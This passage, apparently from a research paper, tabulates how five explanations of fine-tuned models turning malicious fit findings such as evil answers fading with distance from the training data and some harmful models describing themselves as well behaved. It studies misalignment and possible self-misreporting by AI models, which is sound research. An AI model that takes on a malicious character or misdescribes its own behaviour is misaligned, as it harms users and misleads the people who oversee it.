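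The table compares five explanations with the main findings. "Allowed" means the explanation is consistent with the finding but would not have predicted it, and "against" means the finding counts against the explanation in its simple form.

| Finding | One malicious character | Several characters, or one that depends on the prompt | Similarity to the training data | Erosion of post-training | Damage to all characters |
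|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil answers become rarer with distance from the training data | Against | Allowed | Predicted | Allowed | No prediction |
| Recasting the data as code weakens the effect | Allowed | Allowed | Predicted | No prediction | No prediction |
| In most models, a prompted villain is evil on different prompts | Against | Allowed | Predicted | Allowed | Allowed |
| Good answers to the same prompts do little harm | Predicted | Predicted | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
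| A model without safety training becomes just as malicious | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Against | Allowed |
| Unrelated characters become extreme and inconsistent | Against | Against | No prediction | No prediction | Predicted |
| Some harmful models describe themselves as well behaved | Against, unless they lie | Allowed | No prediction | Allowed | Allowed |
| Models with equal misalignment rates behave differently | Against | Allowed | Allowed | No prediction | No prediction |
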